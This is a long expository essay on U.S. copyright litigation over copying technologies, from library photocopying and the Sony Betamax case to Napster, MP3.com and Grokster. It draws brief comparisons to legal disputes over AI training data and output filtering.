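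Judge Philip Nichols, dissenting, pointed out that courts have discretion over injunctions and could refuse an unconscionable one. He called the ruling "the Dred Scott decision of copyright law", after the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, because he expected libraries to conclude that copyright owners had no rights they needed to respect. Nichols seems to have been right about injunctions, but he did not really answer the majority's practical worry that libraries had no workable way to buy licences from all the publishers whose journals they copied.

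Williams & Wilkins v. United States does not fit Jane Ginsburg's proposal that courts are more sympathetic to copyright owners who want payment than to those who want to block a technology. The publisher asked only for payment, and it lost partly because the court thought other publishers might ask for more.

In *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four, with Justice Harry Blackmun not taking part, and affirmed the judgment in a one-sentence opinion. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place but sets no precedent for other courts.

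### The library exemption and the Copyright Clearance Center

The Court of Claims majority had called its ruling a "holding operation" until Congress acted. Samuelson (2025) says in *Generative AI*, a talk on earlier copyright disputes, that librarians and educators wanted a broad exemption for research and teaching, while publishers and authors wanted a licence for every copy. In the Copyright Act of 1976, Congress gave libraries an exemption and left most educational copying to fair use.

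Under the exemption, a library may make one copy of one article for a reader's private study or research, as long as the library seeks no commercial advantage. The exemption does not cover systematic copying. Libraries may obtain copies of articles from one another for their readers, but not so many that the copies replace a subscription. These rules resemble the limits that the two government libraries had set for themselves, but add a safeguard against the lost subscriptions that had worried the trial judge.

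Congressional committees had also encouraged publishers and users to set up an efficient way of licensing photocopies. In 1977 publishers, authors and users founded the non-profit Copyright Clearance Center. A company that signed up could copy articles from any registered journal without asking first, and paid a fee afterwards. This was a collective licence like ASCAP's, but publishers could choose whether to register. A federal commission concluded in the late 1970s that licensing did not yet need to be mandatory.

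### Kinko's, Texaco and a shop in Ann Arbor

Copy shops near universities sell coursepacks, bound sets of readings that a professor has chosen for a class. In March 1991 Judge Constance Baker Motley, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled that the Kinko's chain had infringed copyright by selling coursepacks without the publishers' permission. Many shops then began asking for permission for the first time, as Judge David Nelson recounted in a later coursepack case.

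Texaco, the oil company, copied journal articles for its own use. Its library passed its few subscription copies around the company's 400 to 500 research scientists, who photocopied whatever they wanted to keep. A group of 83 publishers, led by the American Geophysical Union, sued over the copying. To avoid examining every scientist's files, the two sides picked one at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering. They tried the case on eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* that the publishers had found in his office, five of which he had never used.

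Pierre Leval, the judge whose article gave the Supreme Court the idea of transformative use, ruled against Texaco in 1992, and a federal appeals court affirmed in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Chief Judge Jon Newman wrote that Chickering, a Texaco scientist, had copied the articles mainly to keep them on a shelf, the same reason people buy journals. The factual nature of the articles favoured Texaco, but copying them whole counted against it. The evidence about lost subscriptions was weak on both sides, since Leval had found that Texaco would buy only somewhat more subscriptions if it couldn't photocopy. Lost licence fees settled the fourth factor, market harm, against Texaco. By then many large companies were buying photocopying licences from the Copyright Clearance Center, and one was available for the *Journal of Catalysis*, where the articles had appeared.

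Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, predicted that companies would have to post an intellectual property lawyer at each copy machine. Newman replied that thousands of cabarets paid music royalties without posting lawyers. If Texaco disliked the available licences, he added, it could buy another subscription for each researcher who wanted one. The parties settled in 1995, and the Supreme Court never heard the case.

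James Smith owned Michigan Document Services, a copy shop in Ann Arbor. He had studied fair use in a law library and decided that Judge Motley's ruling against Kinko's was wrong. He paid no permission fees and advertised that professors would not have to wait for publishers to reply. Three publishers sued over excerpts from six books, which ranged from 17 pages, or 5 percent of the book, to 95 pages, or 30 percent.

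The trial judge awarded $5,000 per work, $30,000 in all, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *coursepack publisher liable copying without permission*. A three-judge appeals panel ruled for Smith in February 1996, but later that year the full appeals court reheard the case and ruled against him 8–5, in an opinion by Nelson. The court sent the damages back for reconsideration because Smith had reasonably believed that the copying was lawful.

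### The circularity objection

Texaco had objected that counting lost licence fees was circular. Whenever someone copies a work without paying, its owner can claim to have lost the fee it would have charged. But the owner is entitled to a fee only if the copying needed permission, which is what a fair use case decides. If every lost fee counted as market harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. The Court of Claims had made this point in 1973 and refused to count lost royalties at all.

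Newman agreed that lost fees should not always count, and included only those from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Authors rarely license parodies of their own work, so the law recognises no lost fee when a parodist does not pay. Photocopying was different because publishers had created a working market for licences. Newman thought it sensible to treat copying as less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it, and argued that this reasoning is circular only if the availability of a licence settles the case by itself. Congress had also limited what libraries could copy and encouraged a licensing system, which would have made little sense if publishers had no right to charge.

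Newman's limit excludes imaginary markets but does less to exclude markets that exist because of earlier rulings. Many copy shops started paying for permission only after Kinko's lost. Five years later, Nelson treated permission fees, which were bringing the three publishers nearly $500,000 a year, as the income that copying like Smith's would destroy. If Kinko's had won, some of that income would presumably never have existed.

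Nelson replied that the objection went too far, because even someone who printed an entire book without permission could call the owner's claim to lost revenue circular. The example doesn't quite work, because a pirated edition takes sales from the original, and a court can count those lost sales without assuming that anybody owed a fee. Nelson had stronger support in a 1985 case about excerpts that *The Nation* had printed from President Ford's unpublished memoirs. In that case, the Supreme Court counted harm to the market for licensing excerpts.

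### Licences or profit

Within about twenty years, courts ruled both for and against people using photocopiers. The libraries that won in 1973 were non-profit and had no easy way to buy licences. Kinko's, Texaco and Smith were in business and could have bought licences. Because the cases differed in both ways, the results alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

The opinions suggest that the availability of licences mainly decided the outcome, at least for Texaco. Newman thought Leval had put too much weight on the company's for-profit status, since it made no money directly from the copies. He expressly left open what would have happened if no licence had been available. In the copy shop case, Nelson presumed Smith's use unfair because Smith was selling the copies for profit, but he added that the publishers would have won without that presumption because of the lost fees.

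However, one publisher's willingness to sell licences was not enough. Williams & Wilkins already sold them before it lost, and one research foundation had agreed to pay it five cents a page. The Copyright Clearance Center let anyone making copies pay many publishers through one body.

Profit still seems to matter once licences are on sale. Samuelson notes that publishers won only in part when they sued over book chapters that Georgia State University professors had posted online. After *Texaco*, educators feared that publishers would sue them too and that courts would make them buy photocopying licences, but this did not happen. Federal agencies did come under some pressure to pay, as the Copyright Clearance Center tried to sell licences to the Commerce Department and others. In *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*, Moss (1999) gave the Justice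 Department's advice that agencies buying a licence should exclude from it any copying they believed in good faith to be lawful.

The law had also changed in the publishers' favour. In 1973 the Court of Claims doubted that the word "copy" in the 1909 Act fully applied to journals, and it counted the lack of evidence of harm against the publisher. By 1994 a new statute was in force, and Newman placed the burden of proving fair use on Texaco. Libraries would therefore have found it harder to win again in the 1990s, even if nobody had been selling licences.

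Texaco probably lost because it could have bought a licence, and a non-profit copier in the same position would probably have had a better chance. None of the four cases involved a business that had no practical way to pay, so they give little guidance on how a court would treat one.

These cases did not threaten the photocopier itself, since no publisher sued its manufacturer and a company that lost could keep copying if it paid. Courts may count lost licence fees only where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, so copyright owners have a reason to start selling licences before a court rules, as some publishers are now doing with AI training data.

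## The video recorder: Sony v. Universal

On November 11, 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony, which had begun selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, the year before. No publisher had sued the maker of a photocopier. Congress had passed a new Copyright Act three weeks earlier, after about twenty years of work, but had not considered whether manufacturers of copying machines could be liable. Jessica Litman (2015), in *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31*, found that witnesses had discussed photocopiers and tape recorders at length without anyone proposing to hold the manufacturers responsible.

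Sony copied no programmes itself, so the studios relied on secondary liability. They had to show that Sony's customers infringed, and their lawyers wanted one of those customers as a defendant. They chose William Griffiths, a Betamax owner and client of their own law firm, who agreed to be sued. The studios asked him for no money, but they sought damages, profits and an injunction from Sony. According to Time's *VTRs are legal for home use*, they demanded that Sony stop making and distributing the Betamax or modify it so that it could not record copyrighted material. Universal may also have had a commercial motive. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case*, Universal's parent company was about to test-market its own videodisc system.

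A Betamax still cost between $875 and $1,000 at the time of the trial, and in 1980 only about one in a hundred homes with a television had a video recorder of any make.

### What owners did with the machine

Judge Warren Ferguson heard the case in a five-week trial in Los Angeles in early 1979. Both sides had commissioned telephone surveys of Betamax owners the previous summer, and he set out the results in *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of America* (1979). The studios' researchers interviewed 805 people, and about 75 percent of them used the machine at least half the time for *time-shifting*, which means recording a programme to watch it later. Sony's researchers interviewed 998 people, and 96 percent had recorded programmes that they would otherwise have missed. Of the recordings Sony's respondents had watched in the past month, they had watched about 70 percent only once. About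 82 percent watched at least as much regular television as before, and 83 percent said that the Betamax had not changed how often they went to the cinema.

Some figures were better for the studios. The people they interviewed owned an average of nearly 32 cassettes each. About 58 percent said they cut out commercials sometimes, rarely or never, which suggests that roughly four in ten did so more often. Advertisers pay for broadcast television, so viewers who skip commercials could eventually reduce what stations pay for programmes.

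The surveys also measured behaviour at a time when tape was expensive. A three-hour cassette cost about $21. Griffiths had collected about 100 tapes and meant to build a library, but he found this too expensive and started recording over the old ones. Sony's argument depended on people watching a programme once and erasing it, which they did partly because of the price of tape.

The studios' main difficulty was proving harm. They admitted that the Betamax had not yet cost them measurable revenue. Universal's cinema division had made record profits in 1978, and Disney's profits had risen for the eleventh straight year. Their executives predicted that recorders would break up the audience for live broadcasts and use up interest in reruns, but none could say when, or after how many sales, the damage would begin.

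Ferguson ruled for Sony on every point. He held that recording free broadcasts at home for private use did not infringe, that Sony would not be liable even if it did, and that he could not grant the injunction even if Sony were liable. He relied partly on a 1971 report on sound recordings, in which a House committee said it did not intend to restrain private home taping. He left open the questions of pay television, tape swapping and recording for use outside the home.

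### A royalty instead of a ban

The Ninth Circuit reversed this ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corporation of America* (October 1981). Judge Kilkenny thought that Ferguson had started from the wrong question by looking for evidence that Congress wanted to give studios control over home recording. He said that Congress had already given owners control over all copying, subject to the exceptions it listed, and home video recording was not on the list. The 1971 report concerned audio, so it did not help Sony.

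He also rejected fair use. He reasoned that the defence had traditionally protected "productive use", in which a second author does something with the first author's work. A critic who quotes a film makes productive use of it, but a viewer who tapes it to watch later uses it for its ordinary purpose. Kilkenny thought it unfair to make the studios prove the effect of one defendant's conduct. He would have asked how mass copying affected the market, and he thought it clearly tended to shrink it. In his view, Sony was liable because it knew that customers would record copyrighted programmes and had sold the Betamax mainly for that purpose.

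Kilkenny sent the case back to the trial court to choose a remedy. He noted that an owner who proves continuing infringement normally gets a permanent injunction, but he also cited a leading copyright treatise, whose author had suggested that a court could award damages or a continuing royalty if a ban on photocopying would badly injure the public. Kilkenny thought such a remedy might suit the Betamax. In the library photocopying case, the Court of Claims had thought the middle course of a court-ordered royalty was unavailable.

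He was concerned about the public, not Sony. He wrote that a defendant has "no right to expect a return on investment" from infringing activity. On this reasoning, a company could not protect itself by building a large business before the court ruled.

### The Supreme Court's two holdings

The Supreme Court heard argument in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* in January 1983, ordered a second argument for October, and ruled for Sony on January 17, 1984. The vote was five to four, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion.

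The Court held that time-shifting is fair use. Suppose a woman records an afternoon serial while she is at work, watches it that evening and erases it. Stevens classed this as noncommercial. She has copied the whole programme, which normally counts against fair use, but the broadcaster had already invited her to watch it all for free. For a noncommercial use, Stevens required the copyright owner to show a "meaningful likelihood of future harm" to the market, either from the use itself or from its becoming widespread. The studios had failed to show any such likelihood. The holding did not extend to viewers who kept a permanent library of films.

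By contrast, Stevens said that courts could presume harm from a commercial use. Litman describes how this worked badly for biographers, parodists and news organisations, whose uses had long been fair even though they earned money. The Court abandoned the presumption in 1994, in the case about 2 Live Crew's parody. An AI company that copies books for a commercial product therefore does not face that presumption, but it also does not get the advantage that Stevens gave home viewers.

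The other holding concerned Sony's own liability. Sony's only contact with its customers was the sale of the machine, and it knew only that some of them might infringe. Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis, so he borrowed a rule from patent law. A company that sells an ordinary article of commerce is not liable just because some buyers use it to infringe a patent, provided the article is suitable for substantial lawful uses. Otherwise the patent owner would in effect control sales of a product the patent does not cover. The rule protects a seller of copying equipment if the equipment is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

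The recorder had two kinds of noninfringing use. Unauthorised time-shifting was fair use, and many copyright owners did not mind people recording their programmes. Sony's survey put sports at 7.3 percent of all recording, and representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object. Universal and Disney owned only a small share of what people taped and had no right to stop the rest. The other owners' consent might have been enough for Sony to win even if taping a Universal film had infringed. The Court has since added liability for companies that induce infringement, in *Grokster*, and in 2026 it made intent the test.

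EFF expects the rule to protect AI companies whose customers generate infringing works, because the tools clearly have lawful uses. The rule does not protect the companies for the copies they make themselves in training.

### Deference to Congress

Stevens wrote that when Congress "has not plainly marked our course", courts should be cautious about expanding copyright to cover new technology. He called judges' reluctance to do so a recurring theme and cited the rulings on piano rolls, cable television and library photocopying, all of which copyright owners had lost. He did not include *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle*, in which the Court had ruled for composers against a hotel that relayed radio broadcasts.

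Deferring to Congress does not by itself decide who wins. Kilkenny had also said that new exceptions were a matter for the legislature, but he ruled for the studios. He and Stevens disagreed about what the law was in the meantime. Kilkenny read the 1976 Act as giving owners control over every form of copying that Congress had not exempted, while Stevens was unwilling to assume that Congress had given them control over something it had never considered.

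Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent, which Justices Thurgood Marshall, Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist joined, followed Kilkenny's reading. Blackmun reasoned that Congress knew how to exempt single copies, because it had let libraries make one for a reader's private study, but it had written no such exemption for home recording. He would have limited fair use to productive uses, and for other uses he would have required copyright owners to show only a potential for harm. He thought the studios had shown this, because people who buy a machine to watch programmes at a more convenient time are evidently willing to pay for that convenience, and the studios had lost the chance to sell it to them.

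That argument is open to the circularity objection from the photocopying cases, because the studios were entitled to charge for time-shifting only if viewers needed their permission. Blackmun would have held Sony liable if practically all of the recording infringed, and would have sent the case back for findings on how much did.

Blackmun had the better argument from the statute's text, but that text made ordinary viewers lawbreakers, a result not even the studios wanted.

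### How close Sony came to losing

The justices' private papers show that Sony was lucky to be heard. The Court needs four votes to accept a case, and only Blackmun, Stevens, Sandra Day O'Connor and Chief Justice Warren Burger voted to take this one. Blackmun and O'Connor both leaned towards the studios. If either had voted no, Kilkenny's ruling would have stood and the case would have gone back to the trial court for a remedy.

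O'Connor's clerk had advised her to vote no, according to *The O'Connor Papers*, a post on the technology-policy blog Disruptive Competition Project. In a May 1982 memo, the clerk acknowledged that "millions of Americans" used recorders and that the ruling threatened an industry, but thought the Court should give Congress time to act on the legislation it was considering. Another memo, written before the argument, recommended a narrow ruling for the studios, on the theory that Congress had known about video recorders in 1976 and had deliberately left the problem to the courts.

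After the first argument, a majority favoured the studios, and Blackmun began writing the Court's opinion. On January 24, 1983, Stevens wrote to him arguing that copyright did not cover a single copy made at home for private use. The University of Michigan's *The Betamax Case* reproduces his reasons. He was concerned about privacy in the home and reluctant to label millions of people lawbreakers without fair warning. He also did not want to impose a heavy retroactive penalty on a company that had developed a useful new product, especially when the studios had not yet suffered any harm. Litman adds that he worried about "truly staggering liability", because the Act set a minimum award for every work infringed, even innocently.

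Stevens could not find five votes for a general exemption for home copying, so he rewrote his argument around fair use. Blackmun was less flexible. The copyright lawyer William Patry writes in *Justice Blackmun and Sony* (2005) that Blackmun began with a fragile six-to-three majority. In June 1983 O'Connor told him that she would accept his conclusion that home recording was not fair use, but not his rejection of Ferguson's findings on harm. She also wanted the opinion to protect products capable of substantial noninfringing use. Justice William Brennan urged Blackmun to make her changes. Blackmun offered some concessions but still wanted users to have to disprove harm, and he lost Brennan. On June 28 he wrote to O'Connor that "five votes are not that important to me" when legal principles were at stake. Stevens was willing to accommodate O'Connor on contributory infringement, according to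 the Disruptive Competition Project, and her vote gave him his majority.

Blackmun had taken no part in the 1975 photocopying case, which ended in a tie, because he had been a lawyer for the Mayo Clinic. According to Litman, his notes indicate that he would have voted against the libraries, which would have given the publisher the win. Each of the two early fair use victories for people who copied whole works therefore depended on a single justice.

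### Whether the number of users mattered

According to Litman, about four million people owned a Betamax by the time Stevens was writing, roughly one for every twenty television homes. That number clearly mattered to Stevens, who mentioned the millions of potential lawbreakers in his first letter. It was probably also one reason the Court agreed to hear the case.

The popularity of video recorders does not explain the result very well. O'Connor had read about the millions of users in 1982, and she still sided with the studios after the first argument. She asked Blackmun to change his treatment of the trial evidence and of the standard for selling a product with lawful uses. The four justices who voted against Sony knew just as much about the recorders' popularity.

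Under the fair use test, a large number of users can hurt the defendant. Stevens asked what would happen to the studios' market if the practice became widespread. If time-shifting had done measurable damage, each new Betamax owner would have weakened Sony's defense. The rule on selling equipment depends on a product's lawful uses, not on how many people use it, so it would not protect a popular machine with practically no lawful use.

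If Ferguson had found that recorders were costing the studios money, O'Connor would probably have stayed with Blackmun and Sony would probably have lost. She accepted his view of fair use and objected mainly to overriding Ferguson's findings in Sony's favour. Even then, the changes she wanted might have spared Sony liability for selling the machine.

The timing of the lawsuit helped Sony. The studios sued before they had losses to prove, and their survey evidence dated from 1978, when recorders were rare and tape was expensive. The final ruling came more than five years later, by which time millions of people owned recorders. A copyright owner who sues early may have no harm to show, but waiting will mean facing a larger group of users whom judges may be reluctant to disturb.

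### The royalty that Congress did not pass

The number of owners probably mattered more in Congress. Between Kilkenny's ruling and the Supreme Court's, Congress held seven hearings and considered nine bills on home recording. The studios' and manufacturers' bills both freed viewers from liability, but the studios' bills also made manufacturers pay a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Jack Valenti, the studios' chief lobbyist, compared the recorder to the Boston Strangler in his testimony. A few minutes later he said he owned a recorder and was not worried about being sued.

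After losing in the Supreme Court, the studios went back to Congress. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported in 1984 that Valenti was suggesting a royalty of $25 a machine and 25 cents a tape, which would have raised about $57 million in 1982. A $25 fee was less than 3 percent of the price of a Betamax in 1979, so it would hardly have deterred buyers. But the studios' lobbyists were up against millions of recorder owners, who voted in every congressional district, and Congress never passed the royalty.

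This outcome breaks the pattern of piano rolls and cable television, where copyright owners lost in court and Congress then gave them a compulsory licence. The studios needed one less than composers had in 1909, because stations and networks were still paying them for every programme that viewers recorded, while composers had no other way to be paid for piano rolls.

Record companies did better, but not until 1992. They argued that *Sony* did not make home audio taping lawful, and the makers of tape recorders replied that their machines had substantial noninfringing uses. The Audio Home Recording Act, the compromise over digital tape, divided its royalty among record companies, performers, composers and music publishers. In return, members of Congress insisted that the act protect home copying. According to Litman, the copyright owners agreed because this seemed to concede little, since the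 *Sony* ruling already presumed that such copying was fair.

The manufacturers had reasons to agree to a royalty on digital tape that they did not have with video. Digital tape recorders were a new product that few people owned, and the songwriters' lawsuit could have kept Sony's off the market. The makers of video recorders already had millions of customers and, after January 1984, a Supreme Court ruling in their favour.

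*Sony* protected later products too. The Los Angeles Times' *Betamax Legacy Plays On* (2004) credits the ruling with letting manufacturers sell CD burners, DVD recorders and portable music players without Hollywood's approval. In 1998 Congress limited that freedom by banning products made mainly to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. The Betamax itself lost out because buyers preferred the rival VHS format.

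The studios, meanwhile, earned money from recorders without a royalty. Universal had already begun selling films on videodisc before Ferguson ruled. As recorders spread, reaching about one in five homes with a television by 1985, the studios sold films on cassette to recorder owners and rental shops. By the late 1980s Americans were spending more on videocassettes than on cinema tickets.

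## File sharing: Napster, Grokster and Cox

Napster is the main counterexample to the claim that courts let widely used copying technologies continue. It closed in 2001 under a court order, before any trial, although it seemed to deserve the protection that Sony had won. It gave away a program that people used to copy music from one another, but it copied no songs itself. It also gained users much faster than Sony's video recorder had.

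A college student created Napster to help his roommate swap music. Eighteen record companies sued in December 1999, and a group of songwriters and music publishers followed a month later. By the summer of 2000, users were sharing about 10,000 files a second, and the company's internal documents forecast 75 million users by the end of the year, according to Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000). Measured use was lower, peaking at 26.4 million home users in February 2001, about half of them in the United States, according to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*.

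Napster had investors too, including the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad, which paid $13 million for a fifth of the company in May 2000, five months after the record companies sued. But an entrenched technology also needs lawful users, and Napster had few. A statistician working for the record companies sampled 1,150 files on Napster and found that copyright owners held the rights to at least 87 percent of them. Napster pointed to its programme for promoting new artists, but it had added this to its website only after the lawsuit began, and the list of new artists included established acts such as Britney Spears and Nirvana.

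### An index on Napster's own computers

Suppose a student keeps 50 songs in a folder on her computer. When she logs on, the Napster program sends the names of the files, but not the songs, to the company's servers, which add them to an index of the files connected users are offering. When another user searches for a band, a server checks the index and returns a list of matching files. If he picks one of hers, the server gives his computer the internet address of her computer, and his computer copies the song directly from hers.

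Napster lost the case because of the index that made it easy to use, as Judge Robert Beezer explained in the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the appeal from Patel's order.

Napster first argued that its users were making fair use of the music, so there was no infringement for which it could be secondarily liable. It said some users were trying songs before buying them and others were downloading music they already owned on CD. Beezer saw two differences from the Betamax case. Viewers who taped a programme kept the tape at home, while Napster users who listed a song offered it to millions of strangers. The record companies also had evidence of harm, which the film studios had lacked. One study found that file sharing had reduced album sales in college markets, and the companies were already investing in selling downloads, which was difficult while Napster's users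 gave the music away.

Napster's expert had concluded that file sharing generated more CD sales than it displaced. Judge Patel gave this little weight because the expert had hardly supervised the survey behind it. Judge Beezer thought that even a rise in CD sales would not have been decisive, because copyright owners were also entitled to develop the market for downloads.

Napster's second argument relied on the rule from *Sony* that a company is not liable merely for selling a product capable of substantial lawful uses. Patel had rejected it because she found so little lawful use. Beezer thought she was wrong to consider only how people were using the system at the time and ignore how they could use it later. Napster won part of its argument about *Sony* but still lost the appeal.

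Beezer reasoned that *Sony* stops a court from presuming that a company knows about infringement just because its product makes infringement possible. But the record companies had evidence that Napster actually knew. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and one of the founders had written that the company should stay ignorant of its users' real names because they were "exchanging pirated music". Napster said it had closed the accounts of the users who offered the reported files, but it had failed to remove the songs from its system, and some were still available. This was enough for contributory liability under the test of knowledge and material contribution that the Ninth Circuit then used.

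Beezer also found vicarious liability likely, and held that *Sony*'s rule did not apply to it. Napster charged nothing, but it planned to make money from a large user base, and copyrighted music drew those users. It had reserved the right to close anyone's account, and it could search its own index for infringing files as easily as a user could. Napster was therefore closer to the dance-hall owner in the older cases than to the landlord.

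### The filter that had to reach zero

Napster asked the judges to make it pay a royalty instead of ordering it to stop. Judge Kilkenny had suggested such a remedy in the Betamax case, but Beezer refused because it would give Napster an "easy out". Napster also argued that the record companies should post a larger bond to cover its losses if the injunction proved wrong. It claimed to be worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, but Patel had accepted an estimate of $60 million to $80 million.

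Beezer narrowed Patel's injunction, which had forbidden Napster to help anyone copy the plaintiffs' music without permission. Under the revised order of March 2001, the record companies had to identify each song and at least one file on Napster's index that contained it. Napster then had to keep searching the index and block every file containing that song, and both sides had to look for variant spellings.

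Napster had a chance to survive by redesigning its service. In its first days of filtering, it screened a list of 135,000 songs, and the average user went from sharing 172 songs to sharing 71, according to InternetNews' *Napster Use Plummets* (2001). But the filter matched names, and users got around it by changing them.

Patel monitored Napster for three months with the help of a technical adviser and found that infringement was continuing. Napster replaced its filter with one that recognised recordings by their sound, and switched off file transfers while it installed it. Patel then ordered the company to keep transfers off until it could show that the filter worked, saying that "the standard is, to get it down to zero". The appeals court suspended her order while it considered Napster's challenge, but the free service did not return. In March 2002, in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*,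 Beezer upheld the order, explaining that the zero standard applied only to songs the copyright owners had reported.

Napster's fate therefore depended heavily on how strictly Patel enforced the order. If she had accepted a filter that caught most of the listed songs, Napster would have kept running with a less attractive service. An AI developer ordered to stop its model reproducing particular works would probably face the same difficulty, since filters on a model's output are also imperfect.

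### MP3.com and damages per CD

Unlike Napster, whose users did the copying, MP3.com copied the music itself. It bought CDs and copied more than 80,000 albums onto its servers, so that customers who already owned an album could listen to it over the internet. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000), Judge Jed Rakoff in New York granted the record companies summary judgment on liability. He found the infringement clear and merely "clothed in the exotic webbing of the Internet". He held that converting a CD to another format did not transform it, and that customers' ownership of the CDs was no defence.

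In September 2000 Rakoff set damages at $25,000 for each CD owned by Universal, the one major record company that had not settled. The law allowed up to $150,000. According to CNNfn's *told to pay label* (2000), MP3.com counted at most 4,700 of Universal's CDs on its servers and Universal counted 10,000, so damages would have been between about $118 million and $250 million. Rakoff said he wanted to deter other internet companies, some of which might think a novel technology made them immune from ordinary law. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that reported on the case, he also thought the prospect of huge profits would tempt others to break the law if he set the figure too low.

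A lawyer had warned the day before that anything above $500 per CD would be a virtual "death sentence" for the company. That was an exaggeration, as MP3.com later settled with Universal for $53.4 million, including legal fees, or more than $5,000 per CD even on Universal's count of the CDs, according to Pinsent Masons in *MP3.com settles with Universal for $53 million*. It had reportedly paid the other four major companies about $20 million each. Those settlements included permission to use the companies' music, so MP3.com had bought its licences after the fact.

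The lawsuit led to MP3.com's sale to Vivendi Universal, the parent of one of the companies that had sued it. Vivendi agreed to the purchase eight months after Universal won its case, when MP3.com claimed 40 million users. It planned to use MP3.com's technology for Duet, an online subscription service it was developing with Sony Music.

### Grokster's design

The 2001 Napster ruling also showed programmers what to avoid. Napster was liable because, through its index, it knew about particular files and could have blocked them. Grokster and StreamCast, which made Morpheus, distributed software that needed no such index.

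Grokster's program turned some of its users' computers into temporary indexes, known as supernodes. A search went from one user's machine to a supernode, which checked its list, passed the search to other supernodes if necessary and sent back the location of the file. Some versions of the system behind Morpheus had no supernodes, and each computer passed the request on to its neighbours. Searches and songs did not travel through the company's servers in either case. People could have gone on swapping files even if Grokster had switched off its own computers.

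The same statistician who had sampled Napster's files found that nearly 90 percent of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted works. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two companies' programs and were sharing billions of files a month. The film studios and record companies notified the defendants of 8 million infringing files, many times more than the RIAA had reported to Napster. The trial judge still granted summary judgment to the two companies for the current versions of their software, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in the 2004 opinion that contains Judge Sidney Thomas's passage about time and market forces. The companies had already distributed the software by the time users copied songs with it, so they could not act on what they knew. Vicarious liability also failed because they could not supervise users.

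The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in June 2005. Justice David Souter held that the lower courts had read *Sony* too broadly, though he did not dispute that the software might have substantial lawful uses. *Sony* prevents courts from inferring a wrongful purpose merely from the sale of a product with lawful uses, but it does not require them to ignore direct evidence of such a purpose. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses.

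The studios had a great deal of evidence that StreamCast and Grokster meant to promote infringement. Souter emphasised, among other things, that both companies had tried to attract Napster's users. StreamCast distributed a program compatible with Napster's, and one of its executives wrote that it would be "positioned to capture the flood of their 32 million users" if a court closed Napster. StreamCast also drafted an advertisement asking where the users went "when the lights went off at Napster". Its chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued, because that was the best way to get in the news. The evidence about Grokster was thinner, but the company had coded its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it, and it sent users a newsletter promoting the popular copyrighted music they could get.

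Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast had blocked organisations it believed were monitoring infringement on its network. Both sold advertising, so their income grew with the amount of copying. Souter said that the advertising income would not have proved unlawful intent by itself, but that it clearly pointed to such intent when considered with the rest of the record.

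The Court did not decide whether the software was legal under *Sony*'s rule, and the six justices who addressed the question split evenly. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two others, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal and too weak for the companies to win without a trial. Justice Stephen Breyer, also joined by two others, compared the share of files that seemed lawful, roughly 10 percent, with the roughly 9 percent of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had authorised. He expected lawful sharing to grow and wanted to protect the development of technology generally, not companies like Grokster. A developer with the same design but less evidence of encouraging infringement might therefore have won.

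### What closing the companies achieved

Grokster closed a few months after the ruling. Rebecca Giblin found that the number of file-sharing programs kept rising after copyright owners had won their suits, which suggests that the closure changed little. The early figures on Napster's users show how the process began.

In March 2001, 10.8 million Americans used Napster at home and 1.2 million used other file-sharing programs, according to MediaPost's *No Napster?* (2001). By August, Napster had 5.5 million users and the others had 6.9 million. The combined total barely changed, from 12.0 million to 12.4 million, but by August the Napster program could only organise and play files that people already had, so the number who could still swap files was nearer 7 million than 12 million. The court order seems to have reduced file sharing for a while, before people found replacements.

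Napster joined MusicNet, a subscription service backed by the record industry, according to Stereophile's *No Slowdown in File Sharing*, and its name and some of its assets later went to another company. Licensed services took years to catch up with what Napster had offered. Apple opened its iTunes music store in 2003, and streaming subscriptions eventually became the record companies' largest source of income. People can still get almost any song over the internet, the use that Napster made popular, but they now usually pay for it or listen to advertisements.

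Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks a win for Napster would have brought this about sooner. For a 2012 article, he interviewed 31 people, including technology company founders, venture capitalists and executives of the record companies and the RIAA. Geist's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) lists the five losses Carrier attributed to the litigation: innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and the "magic" of music. TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* quotes interviewees who said funding for digital music "became a wasteland".

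Some of the companies in the interviews had tried to obey the Napster ruling. One could block close to 100 percent of the files the record companies listed, but the RIAA demanded that it carry none of their music. Another offered the record companies a blank cheque and still had to close. In *Copyright and Innovation*, a reply to his critics, Carrier (2013) recounts that people on both sides told him the record companies would have had to make a deal with Napster if they had lost. Once they had won, they held out for more and demanded such large advance payments that new services failed.

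Steven Marks, the RIAA's general counsel, drew the opposite conclusion in *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth* (2013). He argued that lawsuits combined with vigorous licensing had enabled investment in music, and that the companies that designed their services around the ruling had brought creators no money. Carrier replied to the second point that the record companies had refused to let those services try.

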